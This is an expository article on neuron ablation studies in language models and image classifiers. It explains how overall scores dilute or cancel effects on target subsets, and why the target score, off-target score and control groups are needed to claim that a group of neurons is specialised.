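# Testing whether groups of neurons in language models are specialised: ablation scored on a subset and on the whole task

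## What an ablation test of specialisation is

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Much of its computation happens in small units called neurons, some of which become active on recognisable kinds of text, such as Vietnamese sentences or phrases that end with a range of hours. Researchers often conclude that a group of such neurons serves one function, much as neurologists assign face recognition to one region of the brain. Part of the neurologists' evidence comes from patients with brain damage who can no longer recognise faces but still recognise everyday objects. Ablation provides similar evidence about neural networks. A researcher disables a group of neurons and measures what the model can no longer do.

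When researchers remove a group of neurons to test whether it is specialised, which abilities the model loses matters as much as how large the loss is. If the model loses its French but keeps its German and arithmetic, the researchers have a case for calling the group "French neurons". If it loses all three, the group is very important but not specific to French. Testing only French can't distinguish these two outcomes.

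### What a neuron computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token (a word or a piece of one), the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Here, a neuron is one hidden unit of a feed-forward block. Feed-forward blocks typically hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (Knittel and Pfister, 2026).

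Each neuron has a vector of input weights, w, and an output vector, v. The neuron multiplies the residual stream x by its input weights and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function σ, which gives a single number, the activation:

a = σ(w · x)

The block then adds a × v to the residual stream. An activation of 3 adds three times the output vector, and an activation of 0 adds nothing. In models such as Llama and Gemma, a neuron has two vectors of input weights and combines their results into the activation (*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, 2025), but the block still adds a × v.

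The idea that such a unit might have a describable job owes much to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron in layer 13, for example, was most active on text ending in a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7". But single neurons rarely determined a prediction on their own. In at least 68% of examples, the word a layer ranked highest was not the top word of any one neuron in it.

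### Disabling a group

To ablate a neuron, researchers usually set its activation to zero while the model runs, so the neuron contributes nothing to the rest of the network. Setting the neuron's weights to zero has the same effect. Some researchers use an average activation instead of zero.

Researchers ablate groups of neurons because removing just one can have little effect on a model's predictions. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, spread over six layers, that promote words starting with a vowel after the article "an". Setting all six to zero changed the most likely continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". Over 8,000 prompts ending in "an", the median divergence between the model's predictions before and after ablation was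 4.99, where 0 means no change. Setting six random neurons to zero barely changed most predictions, and neither did removing any single neuron from the group. Shilov and colleagues attribute the latter result to redundancy, since the neurons all promote the same outcome and the other five still produce it when one is removed.

### Pick, ablate, score

In every study of this kind, the researcher picks neurons, ablates them and scores the model before and after. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, did this for semantic roles, the parts that phrases play in a sentence (who acted, when, where, how). To pick neurons, they looked for the main patterns of variation in the activations, kept the patterns that separated one role from another, and took the neurons that contributed most to them. They set those neurons' weights to zero, trained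 the model on questions about roles, and scored its answers both for the role being tested and for all roles together.

Suppose a researcher has found 40 neurons that seem to handle dates. The test has 1,000 questions, and 100 of them ask for a date. Those 100 are the target subset, the examples the neurons are supposed to handle, and the other 900 are the off-target examples. A subset's share, w, is its fraction of the whole test, so w is 0.1 for the date questions.

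| | Questions | Share (w) | Before | After | Change (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target score (dates) | 100 | 0.1 | 80% | 50% | −30 |
| Off-target score (the rest) | 900 | 0.9 | 70% | 69% | −1 |
| Overall score (everything) | 1,000 | 1.0 | 71% | 67.1% | −3.9 |

The change, Δ, is the score after ablation minus the score before, in percentage points. Damage therefore gives a negative Δ, and a positive Δ means the model did better without the neurons. Some researchers subtract in the opposite order, and some report relative losses, which look larger. For example, a fall from 80% to 50% is 30 points, but 37.5% of the original score. If the score is a prediction error, damage raises it.

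### Three claims about the same neurons

"These are date neurons" can mean that the neurons respond to dates, that the model depends on them, or that the model depends on them more for dates than for other things. Papers easily switch between these meanings, but each requires a different measurement.

Neurons that respond to dates show activation selectivity, meaning that they activate more strongly on one kind of input than on others. A researcher can check this without ablation by running the model on sentences with and without dates and comparing the activations. One common method, which *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) applies to psychological concepts, ranks all the sentences by a neuron's activation and measures how well the ranking puts the relevant ones at the top. If 47 of the 50 sentences that most activate a neuron contain a date, the neuron is highly selective. But this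 is a correlation, and other neurons may carry the same information, or the neuron's output may have little effect on the answer.

Neurons can respond to a kind of text without being necessary for the model's performance on it. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) tested neurons that an earlier method had selected because they were active on Vietnamese text. Setting those neurons to zero raised LLaMA2-7B's score on a Vietnamese reading test from 37.2% to 38.3%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 36.0%. Le and Li then selected neurons by tracing the model's output backwards and estimating how much each neuron had contributed to it. Without those neurons, the score fell to 22.3%.

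Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found the same gap in a different way in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* They ranked neurons by how much a small change in each would affect the model's error, then removed the top "English" ones. This hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five of 17 models. When they ranked neurons by strength of activation instead, removing the top ones hurt English significantly more than Chinese in seven of nine models. Whether English appeared to have its own neurons therefore depended on how the neurons were ranked.

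The claim that the model needs the neurons is a claim of importance. To check it, researchers ablate the neurons, score the model, and do the same with a control group of comparable neurons, equal in number and ideally from the same layers. In the invented case, suppose that ablating 40 random neurons from the same layers lowers the score on the date questions by 1 point. Ablating the supposed date neurons lowers it by 30 points, so they are important for dates.

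*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports that ablating the most active 1% of neurons cut performance on medical tasks by 20%, in relative terms, and ablating the top 5% cut it by 62.6%. These neurons clearly matter for medical tasks, but medical scores alone can't distinguish medical neurons from neurons that the model needs for everything.

A control group does not by itself show that neurons are specialised. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) disabled 5,228 neurons, about 1.1% of the total, that it had linked to grammatical categories such as noun and verb. The model's predicted next word changed category 41.2% of the time on average, compared with 3.6% when random neurons were disabled. The paper concluded that the neurons are functionally specialised. The two averages show that the neurons are important, but not whether disabling the noun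 neurons harms the prediction of nouns more than that of verbs.

Functional specialisation is the strongest of the three claims. It means that removing the group harms its target subset clearly more than it harms other examples, and more than removing comparable neurons harms that subset. Checking this requires the target score, the off-target score and a control group. The invented date neurons meet this definition, because removing them lowers the score by 30 points on dates and 1 point elsewhere, while removing the random group lowers the score on dates by 1 point. If removing the date neurons had also lowered the off-target score by 30 points, they would be just as important for dates but not specialised for them.

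A real model may contain something close to that alternative. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 into February. The paper traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's feed-forward block, and found that the model uses the same neurons for weekdays, hours and plain sums. A researcher who had tested only months could easily have concluded that these neurons were specialised for months.

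Specialisation comes in degrees. Ablating Le and Li's Vietnamese group, the one whose loss did real damage, produced a Δ of −14.9 on the Vietnamese test, −10.6 on an English one and −6.5 on a Chinese one. They call such neurons "language-selective but non-exclusive". That seems fair, but the three tests do not share a scale, and the gap between −14.9 and −10.6 is not large.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a far sharper contrast in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. In six models, they identified the most important 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks from four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning). They then disabled each task's neurons and tested the model on every other task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 when they came from different ones.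 Because they disabled every task's neurons in turn, the neurons of one domain also serve as a comparison for those of another.

### Who needs which claim

The distinction has practical weight, because people already act on neurons, and what they want to do decides which claim has to be true.

Activation selectivity can be enough if the goal is only to monitor a model. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict when it will hallucinate (state something plausible but false). Reading these neurons could warn of a hallucination, but changing them would not necessarily fix the answer. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect hallucinated medical answers from the activations of four models. The classifiers scored between 0.77 and 0.86, where 0.5 is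 guessing and 1 is perfect, and 500 random neurons from the same layer did almost as well as the best selection. When they adjusted the neurons most associated with hallucination, the model's answers did not reliably improve.

Pruning, or deleting neurons to make a model smaller and cheaper to run, depends on how important the neurons are, particularly for rare inputs. In the date example, an engineer who looked only at the overall score would see a loss of 3.9 points. They might accept that loss to get a smaller model, and ship one that had lost more than a third of its correct answers about dates.

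Editing a model requires the most specialised neurons, because changing a neuron affects everything else it does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found small sets of neurons that carry single steps of reasoning, such as getting from a city to its state, and changed the model's output by adjusting them. They present this kind of work as a route to overseeing and controlling AI systems. But if the neurons also do other work, an edit will have side effects. For example, changing the 28 neurons of Feucht and colleagues to repair a model's handling of months would also affect its addition.

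The target score and the overall score often lead to different conclusions. In the largest model that Griffiths and Musolesi trained, removing the neurons associated with time lowered the score on time questions by 4.9 points but raised the overall score by 1.0. These figures come from a single training run, so their exact sizes deserve some caution, but the pattern is possible because time questions made up only 8.2% of the examples, and gains on the rest can outweigh the loss. By the target score, the neurons are necessary for time, even though the model does better overall without them. An ablation can also lower the overall score without changing the target score. If it left the score on the 100 date questions at 80% and lowered the score on the other 900 from 70% to 55%, the overall score would drop by 13.5 points. A researcher who looked only at the overall score might take that drop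 as proof that the date neurons mattered for dates.

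## How the overall score averages away a local effect

The overall score can rise while the target score falls because the overall score is an average over all examples. Each subset's change affects that average in proportion to the subset's share of the test, so when a subset makes up only a few percent of the test, even a collapse in its score changes the average only slightly.

### The averaging identity

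Suppose a test has N examples and the model gets a score on each, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The overall score is the sum of these scores divided by N. Now sort the examples into subsets that don't overlap and that together cover the whole test. If subset k has n_k examples with a mean score of S_k, it contributes n_k × S_k to the sum. Dividing by N gives

S_overall = Σ w_k S_k, where w_k = n_k / N

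Ablation changes the scores but leaves the examples alone, so the shares w_k are the same before and after. Subtracting the first overall score from the second gives

Δ_overall = Σ w_k Δ_k

and with only two subsets, the target and everything else,

Δ_overall = w · Δ_target + (1 − w) · Δ_off

For the 1,000-question test with 100 date questions, the weighted average is 0.1 × (−30) + 0.9 × (−1) = −3.9, as before. The identity follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any group of neurons, however the network works.

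A subset's share of the test limits how much a change on that subset can move the overall score. If date questions make up 5% of a test and the model answers 80% of them correctly, then removing its ability to handle dates lowers the overall score by at most 0.05 × 80 = 4 percentage points, provided its answers to the other questions stay the same.

A reader can run the identity backwards when a paper gives the overall and off-target changes but omits the target one:

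Δ_target = (Δ_overall − (1 − w) · Δ_off) / w

This works badly for small subsets, because dividing by the subset's share w magnifies rounding errors. If the share is 5% and both changes are rounded to the nearest 0.1 points, the recovered target change can be wrong by almost 2 points.

### Dilution, ambiguity and sign reversal

Suppose a larger test has 4,000 questions, 200 of them (5%) about dates. Here are three possible results of ablating a group of supposed date neurons.

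| | Δ on dates (200) | Δ on the rest (3,800) | Correct answers, dates / rest | Δ overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | −40 | 0 | −80 / 0 | −2 |
| General damage | −2 | −2 | −4 / −76 | −2 |
| Sign reversal | −20 | +1.5 | −40 / +57 | +0.4 |

In the dilution case, the ablation is highly selective, because all 80 correct answers the model loses are about dates. But 80 answers out of 4,000 is 2 percentage points, which many researchers would put down to noise or to the ordinary effect of damaging a network.

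With general damage, the model also loses 80 correct answers, now spread evenly over the test, and the overall score again falls by 2 points. A researcher who has only the overall score can't tell a selective lesion from a general one, because the score combines two unknowns, the change on dates and the change elsewhere. A fall of 2 points also fits a 60-point loss on dates with a gain of about 1 point elsewhere, or a 10-point gain on dates with a loss of 2.6 points elsewhere. Testing more examples won't resolve the ambiguity, which would remain even if every score were exact.

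In the third case the model loses 40 correct answers about dates and gains 57 on other questions, so the overall score goes up.

When the target score falls, the overall score rises if

Δ_off > (w / (1 − w)) × |Δ_target|

When a subset makes up 5% of the task, the other questions outnumber it 19 to 1, so a gain of just over 1 point on them outweighs a 20-point loss on the subset. The gain has to exceed 2.2 points if the subset is 10% of the task, and 6.7 points if it is 25%. If the gain exactly equals the threshold, the overall score doesn't change.

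Small gains of this kind are plausible because neurons that promote one sort of answer can interfere with other answers. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that their time neurons do this by suppressing more frequent roles.

*The Neighbour's Label* (Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two-part identity in a study without ablation. Models had to predict the next "dialogue act", meaning what the next utterance does, such as asking or informing. They were allowed to see labelled examples from earlier in the dialogue being tested. Copying the previous act's label is right when the speaker continues with the same act and wrong when the act changes. Continuations made up only 9.9% to 23.2% of cases in the study's three collections of dialogues.

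In the recorded meetings that Amini and colleagues used, continuations made up 23.2% of cases. Seeing these examples raised the log probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave to the right act by 2.58 on continuations and lowered it by 0.55 on changes of act. For Mistral-7B, the figures were +2.40 and −0.86. Putting these figures into the identity gives an overall change of about +0.18 for Qwen and −0.10 for Mistral. The overall changes differ in sign, even though both models show the same pattern of large, opposing effects on the two kinds of case. Overall accuracy changed by between −5 and +4 points in every comparison they made.

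### Why this is cancellation and not Simpson's paradox

Sign reversal looks like Simpson's paradox, in which an association between two things disappears or reverses when a researcher splits the population into groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) illustrates it with numbers from Simpson's 1951 paper. With treatment, 8 of 13 men and 12 of 27 women recover. Without it, 4 of 7 men and 2 of 5 women do. The recovery rate is higher with treatment among both men (61.5% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%), but overall it is 50% with treatment (20 of 40) and without it (6 of 12).

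Each overall recovery rate is an average of the men's and women's rates, weighted by their shares of the group. Men recover more often than women with or without the treatment, and they make up 7 of the 12 untreated patients but 13 of the 40 treated ones, so their higher rate counts for more in the untreated average.

When an ablation test uses fixed examples, each subset's weight in the overall score stays the same, because the model answers the same questions before and after. The overall change is then a weighted average of the subset changes, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them or higher than the highest. If every subset gets worse, the overall score gets worse. So when the target score falls and the overall score rises, some other subset must have improved, and the researcher can look for it.

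Some writers use "Simpson's paradox" more broadly. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) attributes it to either an imbalance between the groups, as with Simpson's patients, or effects that differ between subgroups, which would include sign reversal. The narrower use seems better for ablation because the two problems need different fixes. Reporting the subset scores reveals cancellation, but fixing a true Simpson reversal requires scoring both models on the same examples.

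A gain elsewhere can cancel out a loss on a subset even when the subset is large. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three language models to avoid gender bias and then tested them for nine kinds of bias. In half the test questions, the context doesn't contain the answer, so the model should decline to choose. Across both halves together, scores improved for most kinds of bias, but on the questions without an answer in the context, all three models got significantly worse at those about physical appearance. Because the halves are equal in size, the combined score can rise despite a loss on one half only if the gain on the other is larger.

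The guarantee that the overall change stays within the range of the subset changes also depends on how change is measured. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with equal weights it holds for differences and ratios of success rates, but not for the log-odds ratio, a measure common in epidemiology. The odds of a right answer are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Suppose ablation takes one half of a test from 90% to 50% and the other half from 50% to 10%, so that overall accuracy goes from 70% to 30%. The odds fall ninefold in each half but only 5.4-fold overall.

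### When a true reversal can happen

The weights can change if the model's behaviour determines which items count. The simplest case is a score computed only on the questions the model answers. An ablated model may refuse more often or produce text that the scoring program can't read, and some researchers drop those items. Here is an invented case with 500 easy and 500 hard questions.

| | Before | After |
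|---|---|---|
| Easy, answered | 450 of 500 (90%) | 430 of 500 (86%) |
| Hard, answered | 200 of 500 (40%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |
| All answered questions | 650 of 1,000 (65%) | 465 of 600 (77.5%) |
| All questions, unanswered ones counted as wrong | 65% | 46.5% |

Accuracy on answered questions falls in both subsets but rises by 12.5 points overall, because the ablated model has stopped answering most of the hard questions. This is Simpson's paradox. Counting unanswered questions as wrong gives each subset the same weight before and after ablation, and overall accuracy then falls by 18.5 points.

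The Kitagawa method, a standard tool in demography, separates the two influences. It splits the difference between two overall rates into a part due to changed rates within the groups and a part due to changed composition. The first part is the sum of each subset's change in accuracy times the average of its two shares. The second is the sum of each subset's change in share times the average of its two accuracies. Here the parts are −4.3 and +16.8 points, which add up to the misleading +12.5. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) compares the method with a similar one from economics.

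Precision has the same weakness. It is the fraction of a model's positive predictions that are right, so its denominator depends on how many positive predictions the model makes. The F1 score combines precision with recall, the fraction of the true items that the model finds, by taking their harmonic mean. Researchers often compute a single F1 for a whole corpus from pooled counts:

F1 = 2 × correct predictions / (all predictions + all true items)

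Suppose a model has to mark names of people and names of companies in a text that contains 100 of each. Before ablation, it marks 100 people, 90 of them correctly, and 300 companies, 80 of them correctly. Its F1 scores are 0.90 for people and 0.40 for companies, and its pooled F1 is 340/600, or 0.57. After ablation, it marks 100 people, 88 of them correctly, and only 20 companies, all correctly. Both F1 scores fall, to 0.88 and 0.33, but the pooled F1 rises to 216/320, or 0.68, because the companies, where the model does badly, now contribute far fewer predictions.

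The identity applies to pooled F1 in one case, when every example has exactly one correct label and the model gives exactly one. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) shows that pooled F1 then equals accuracy.

### Which metrics decompose

The identity holds exactly for any score that is a plain average of one number per example. Accuracy is one such score, and so is F1 when researchers compute it for each answer and then take the mean, as they often do for questions whose answers are short phrases. If the correct answer is "on Friday morning" and the model gives "Friday", precision is 1 and recall is 1/3, so that example contributes an F1 of 0.5 to the average.

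Relative losses are weighted by each group's share of the answers that were correct before ablation, not by its share of the questions. In the 1,000-question test, dates accounted for 11.3% of those correct answers and 10% of the questions. After ablation, the model lost 37.5% of its correct answers about dates and 1.4% of the rest, which gives a weighted average of 5.5% for all correct answers.

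Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, has to be converted back into a loss before it can be split into contributions from subsets of tokens. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and perplexity is e raised to the mean loss. Suppose 5% of the tokens are rare and have a mean loss of 6, while the others have a mean loss of 2.5. The overall loss is 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 2.5 = 2.675, so the perplexity is 14.5. Averaging the two subset perplexities, 403 and 12.2, with the same weights would wrongly give about 32.

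If ablation then raises the loss on rare tokens by 1, their perplexity goes from 403 to 1,097, but the overall loss rises by only 0.05 and the overall perplexity goes from 14.5 to 15.3. A subset's weight in the mean loss is its share of the tokens, so a subset with 5% of the documents but 2% of the tokens would have a weight of 0.02.

Small subsets count for little in the ordinary pooled average, or micro-average. One remedy is macro-averaging, which gives every subset the same weight. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 100 observations in three classes, where 80 observations are classified correctly. The micro-averaged recall is 80.0%, but the macro-averaged recall is 74.4% because one class has a recall of only 50.0%.

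Macro-averaging replaces w_k in the identity with 1/K, where K is the number of subsets. If the date questions are one of five subsets, a 40-point loss on dates now lowers the average by 8 points instead of 2, so dilution is much weaker. But an 8-point loss on every subset would lower the average by the same amount. Cancellation is also still possible. If dates fall by 20 points while the other four subsets gain 5.5 each, the macro-average rises by 0.4. Offsetting that 20-point loss now takes an average gain of 5 points on the other subsets, instead of about 1.

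The result also depends on how the researcher draws the subsets. Merging the other four subsets into one would raise the weight of dates from 20% to 50% without changing any answers. *Why only Micro-F1?* (2022) lists several compromises between the two averages, including weighting each subset in proportion to its size raised to the power 3/4. With 200 date questions and a merged subset of 3,800 others, this would raise the weight of dates from 5% to about 10%.

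The name "macro F1" covers two formulas. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that some researchers average the F1 scores of the classes, while others average precision and recall first and then combine the averages. The two results can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the first is an average of class scores, and even a class's F1 depends partly on examples outside the class, because it counts false alarms. An ablation that made the model mistake prices for dates would lower the F1 for dates without changing its answers on any actual date. Recall avoids this problem because it uses only the true members of the class.

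### Rare-token neurons

Dilution is especially strong at the level of tokens because a few common tokens make up most of any text. If rare tokens were 1% of a text and removing a neuron raised their loss by 0.5, the overall loss would rise by only 0.005.

Three papers from 2025 looked for neurons that matter for rare tokens by scoring ablations on those tokens separately. All three examined the last feed-forward layer of models from the older GPT-2 and Pythia families. They held one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured the change in loss on 25,088 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text. They then ranked the neurons by influence and plotted influence against rank on logarithmic scales. A straight line on such a plot indicates a power law, in which influence declines by a constant factor each time the rank doubles.

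In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) counted correctly spelled English words below the median frequency as rare. In Pythia-410M, the top 1.7% of neurons formed a "plateau", with more influence than the power law predicts, and the bottom 87.4% had almost no influence. But without the same ranking for common tokens, the plateau could just have reflected how influence is distributed in that layer.

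The follow-up, *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), compared rare tokens with common ones. It narrowed the definition of rare to tokens below the 15th percentile of frequency, leaving out the very rarest because they behaved erratically, and treated everything above the 15th percentile as common. Around 1% of neurons formed a plateau for rare tokens. Common tokens showed a smooth decline with no plateau, and this held across several sizes of both model families.

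*No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) reports the same contrast, with a plateau of only 15 to 20 neurons. For common tokens, 95% of neurons were within 0.1 of the fitted line, while the plateau neurons were more than 0.5 above it. It is not entirely clear which tokens counted as rare, because the main text divides tokens at the median, while the appendix defines rare tokens as those with fewer than 100 appearances in a training corpus and common ones as those with more than 10,000.

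These studies give good reason to score the subset, since the plateau appears for rare tokens but not for common ones, which make up most of ordinary text. They are weaker evidence of functional specialisation, because they compare the shapes of two rankings that may have different neurons at the top. A neuron on the rare-token plateau could also have a large effect on common tokens and still fit the power law for those tokens. The direct test would compare the plateau neurons' effect on rare tokens with their effect on common ones.

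### Absolute and signed changes in loss

A further complication is that the two papers by Liu, Wang and Li measure influence by averaging the absolute change in loss on each token. They adopted this measure from *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which studied neurons that make a model less confident by flattening its probabilities. One of these, neuron 2378 in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one web text, for example, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after the token "Mes", and the neuron reduced the loss. The absolute value is useful for such neurons because removing one makes many predictions slightly better and a few much worse. These effects can cancel in a signed average, making a neuron that affects many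 predictions appear to have little influence.

Three invented neurons show what each measure can detect. A positive change in loss is damage.

| Effect of removing the neuron | Mean signed change | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|
| Loss rises by 0.2 on every token | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| Loss rises by 0.2 on half the tokens and falls by 0.2 on the other half | 0 | 0.2 |
| Loss falls by 0.2 on every token | −0.2 | 0.2 |

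The absolute measure detects the second neuron, which the signed measure misses. But it doesn't distinguish between the three neurons, although the model needs the first and would do better without the third. This matters for the rare-token neurons, which Liu and colleagues divide into some that boost rare tokens and others that suppress them. Removing a suppressing neuron should make rare tokens easier to predict, so suppressing neurons wouldn't qualify if "rare-token neuron" means one that the model needs for rare tokens.

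An absolute change also can't be negative, so any disturbance counts as influence. Rare tokens tend to have higher losses, and those losses may well change more whichever neuron is removed. Comparing raw absolute changes between rare and common tokens would then make almost every neuron look specialised for rare ones. This objection applies less to the plateau, because scaling every neuron's influence by the same factor would raise the whole curve without changing its shape.

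Averaging still dilutes absolute changes. The mean absolute change follows the same identity with the same shares, but its terms can't cancel because none is negative. This requires taking the absolute value before averaging. The formula in Liu takes the absolute difference between two losses and shows no average over tokens. If those losses are already averages, the second neuron in the table scores 0 again.

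Reporting both measures takes no extra computation and recovers most of the information that each one loses. If A is the mean absolute change in loss and S is the mean signed change, then (A + S)/2 is the average damage and (A − S)/2 is the average improvement. For the second neuron both are 0.1. If we computed these two averages separately for rare and common tokens, we could tell whether a neuron helps with rare tokens, hinders them or does some of each.

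### What the overall score is good for

The overall score is still useful for measuring how much a set of neurons contributes to the model's performance across the whole test. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) uses it this way to study "universal" neurons, which behave alike in separately trained copies of a model. Removing all the universal neurons in a layer raised the loss much more than removing the others did. The paper has no target subset, so the signed change in loss over all the text is the natural choice.

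The overall score is also appropriate for pruning and for measuring the total damage from an edit, because an engineer needs to know how much worse the model will be for its users on average. In that average, gains on some questions offset losses on others, and rare kinds of question should count for less.

But the weights should then reflect what users ask, and a test rarely has the same mix of questions. The engineer can replace each w_k with the share of actual requests that fall into subset k, but only if the subset scores are available. In the dilution case, removing the date neurons lowers the overall score by 2 points on a test where 5% of the questions concern dates, but would lower it by 24 points in a calendar assistant where 60% of them do.

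## Selective units in image classifiers and early language models

Researchers first reached opposite conclusions from the target score and the overall score in 2018, when they disagreed about whether image classifiers depend on units that are active mainly on one class of image. An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "bedroom", so each class can serve as a target subset. Researchers had already found many of these selective units and often studied them to explain how a network works.

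### Selectivity and overall loss

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues ablated units in three kinds of network in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018). One recognised handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), one sorted small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10), and one sorted larger photographs into 1,000 classes (ImageNet). The two photograph networks were convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs, and Morcos and colleagues counted each map as one unit.

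They measured how selective each unit was by comparing its average activation on different classes:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. The score ranges from 0 for a unit equally active on every class to 1 for a unit active on only one class. If a unit averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else, it scores 0.5. Morcos and colleagues then set each unit to zero and recorded how much the loss rose over the whole test set.

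If networks relied on their selective units, removing the most selective ones should have done the most damage. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, where 1 means identical orderings and −1 means opposite ones. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

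Morcos and colleagues concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that methods based on studying them "may be misleading". In the blog post *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote that "cat neurons" were no more important than neurons that respond to a confusing mix of images.

But overall loss is a poor way to find out whether cat neurons matter for cats. The overall score is an average over classes, so each class counts for 10% of it in CIFAR-10 and 0.1% in ImageNet. If removing a selective unit reduces accuracy on one ImageNet class to zero and leaves the others unchanged, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. That unit would look at most a tenth as important as one whose removal lowers accuracy on every class by 1 point. The increase in loss has no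 such limit, because a confident wrong answer can have a very high loss, but each class still has the same small weight in the average.

### The same test, class by class

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment and scored every class separately. Their main example was AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which they trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene and tested on 200 new images of each.

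One unit in the last convolutional layer was most active on pictures of beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 points on bedrooms. The identity shows how these losses almost disappear in the average.

| | Share of test | Δ | Contribution to overall Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth hostel | 1/365 | −23 | −0.06 |
| Bedroom | 1/365 | −15 | −0.04 |
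| The other 363 classes | 363/365 | about −0.1 on average | about −0.1 |
| All classes | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The third row is approximate because it comes from rounded accuracies, but it suggests that dilution alone was enough to hide the damage, without gains elsewhere.

Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and it also lowered accuracy on fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. But no single ablation in the three layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

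They then correlated selectivity with both kinds of damage. Like Morcos and colleagues, they found that ablating more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy. But when they instead measured damage to the class each ablation hurt most, ablating more selective units did more damage. The two papers therefore agree about overall performance but disagree about whether it is the right test of a selective unit.

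The networks were also trained differently, which may explain part of the contrast. Morcos and colleagues generally used batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations, and found that it made units less selective. Zhou and colleagues did not use it in their basic AlexNet, and when they added it, the largest class losses shrank. Applying dropout, which disables random units during training, to the last convolutional layer shrank them much more.

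Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups. For each class, they chose the units greedily, at each step removing the one that lowered accuracy on that class the most. Averaged over all classes, removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made almost no difference.

Damage to a single class is much easier to see in the overall score when there are only ten classes. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed single units from a small network that recognised handwritten digits. One unit mattered almost exclusively for the digit 1, and removing it lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points. Ones make up about 11% of the test images, so this is roughly the drop expected if the network misclassified every 1. In the scene network, misclassifying every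 image in a class could lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points.

Meyes and colleagues also found a unit whose removal lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7.

### The bias of reporting the worst class

Zhou and colleagues looked at 365 changes for each unit and reported the largest drop. This favours their conclusion, because the largest drop among many noisy changes is usually sizeable even if the unit has no real effect on any class.

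The size of this bias depends on how many answers the ablation changes. Suppose removing a unit turns some right answers wrong and an equal number of wrong answers right, at random. If a fraction d of the answers change and each class has n images, the change in a class's accuracy has a standard deviation of

√(d / n)

The largest drop among 365 independent classes then averages about 2.9 standard deviations. With 200 images per class, this gives the following figures.

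| Answers that change | Standard deviation for one class | Expected largest drop among 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.4 points | 4 points |
| 10% | 2.2 points | 7 points |
| 20% | 3.2 points | 9 points |

So a worst-class drop of 5 points would mean very little. Chance alone would produce typical worst-class drops of 10 points only if removing one unit changed nearly a quarter of all answers, which seems unlikely. Drops of 23 and 50 points are far too large for chance to explain.

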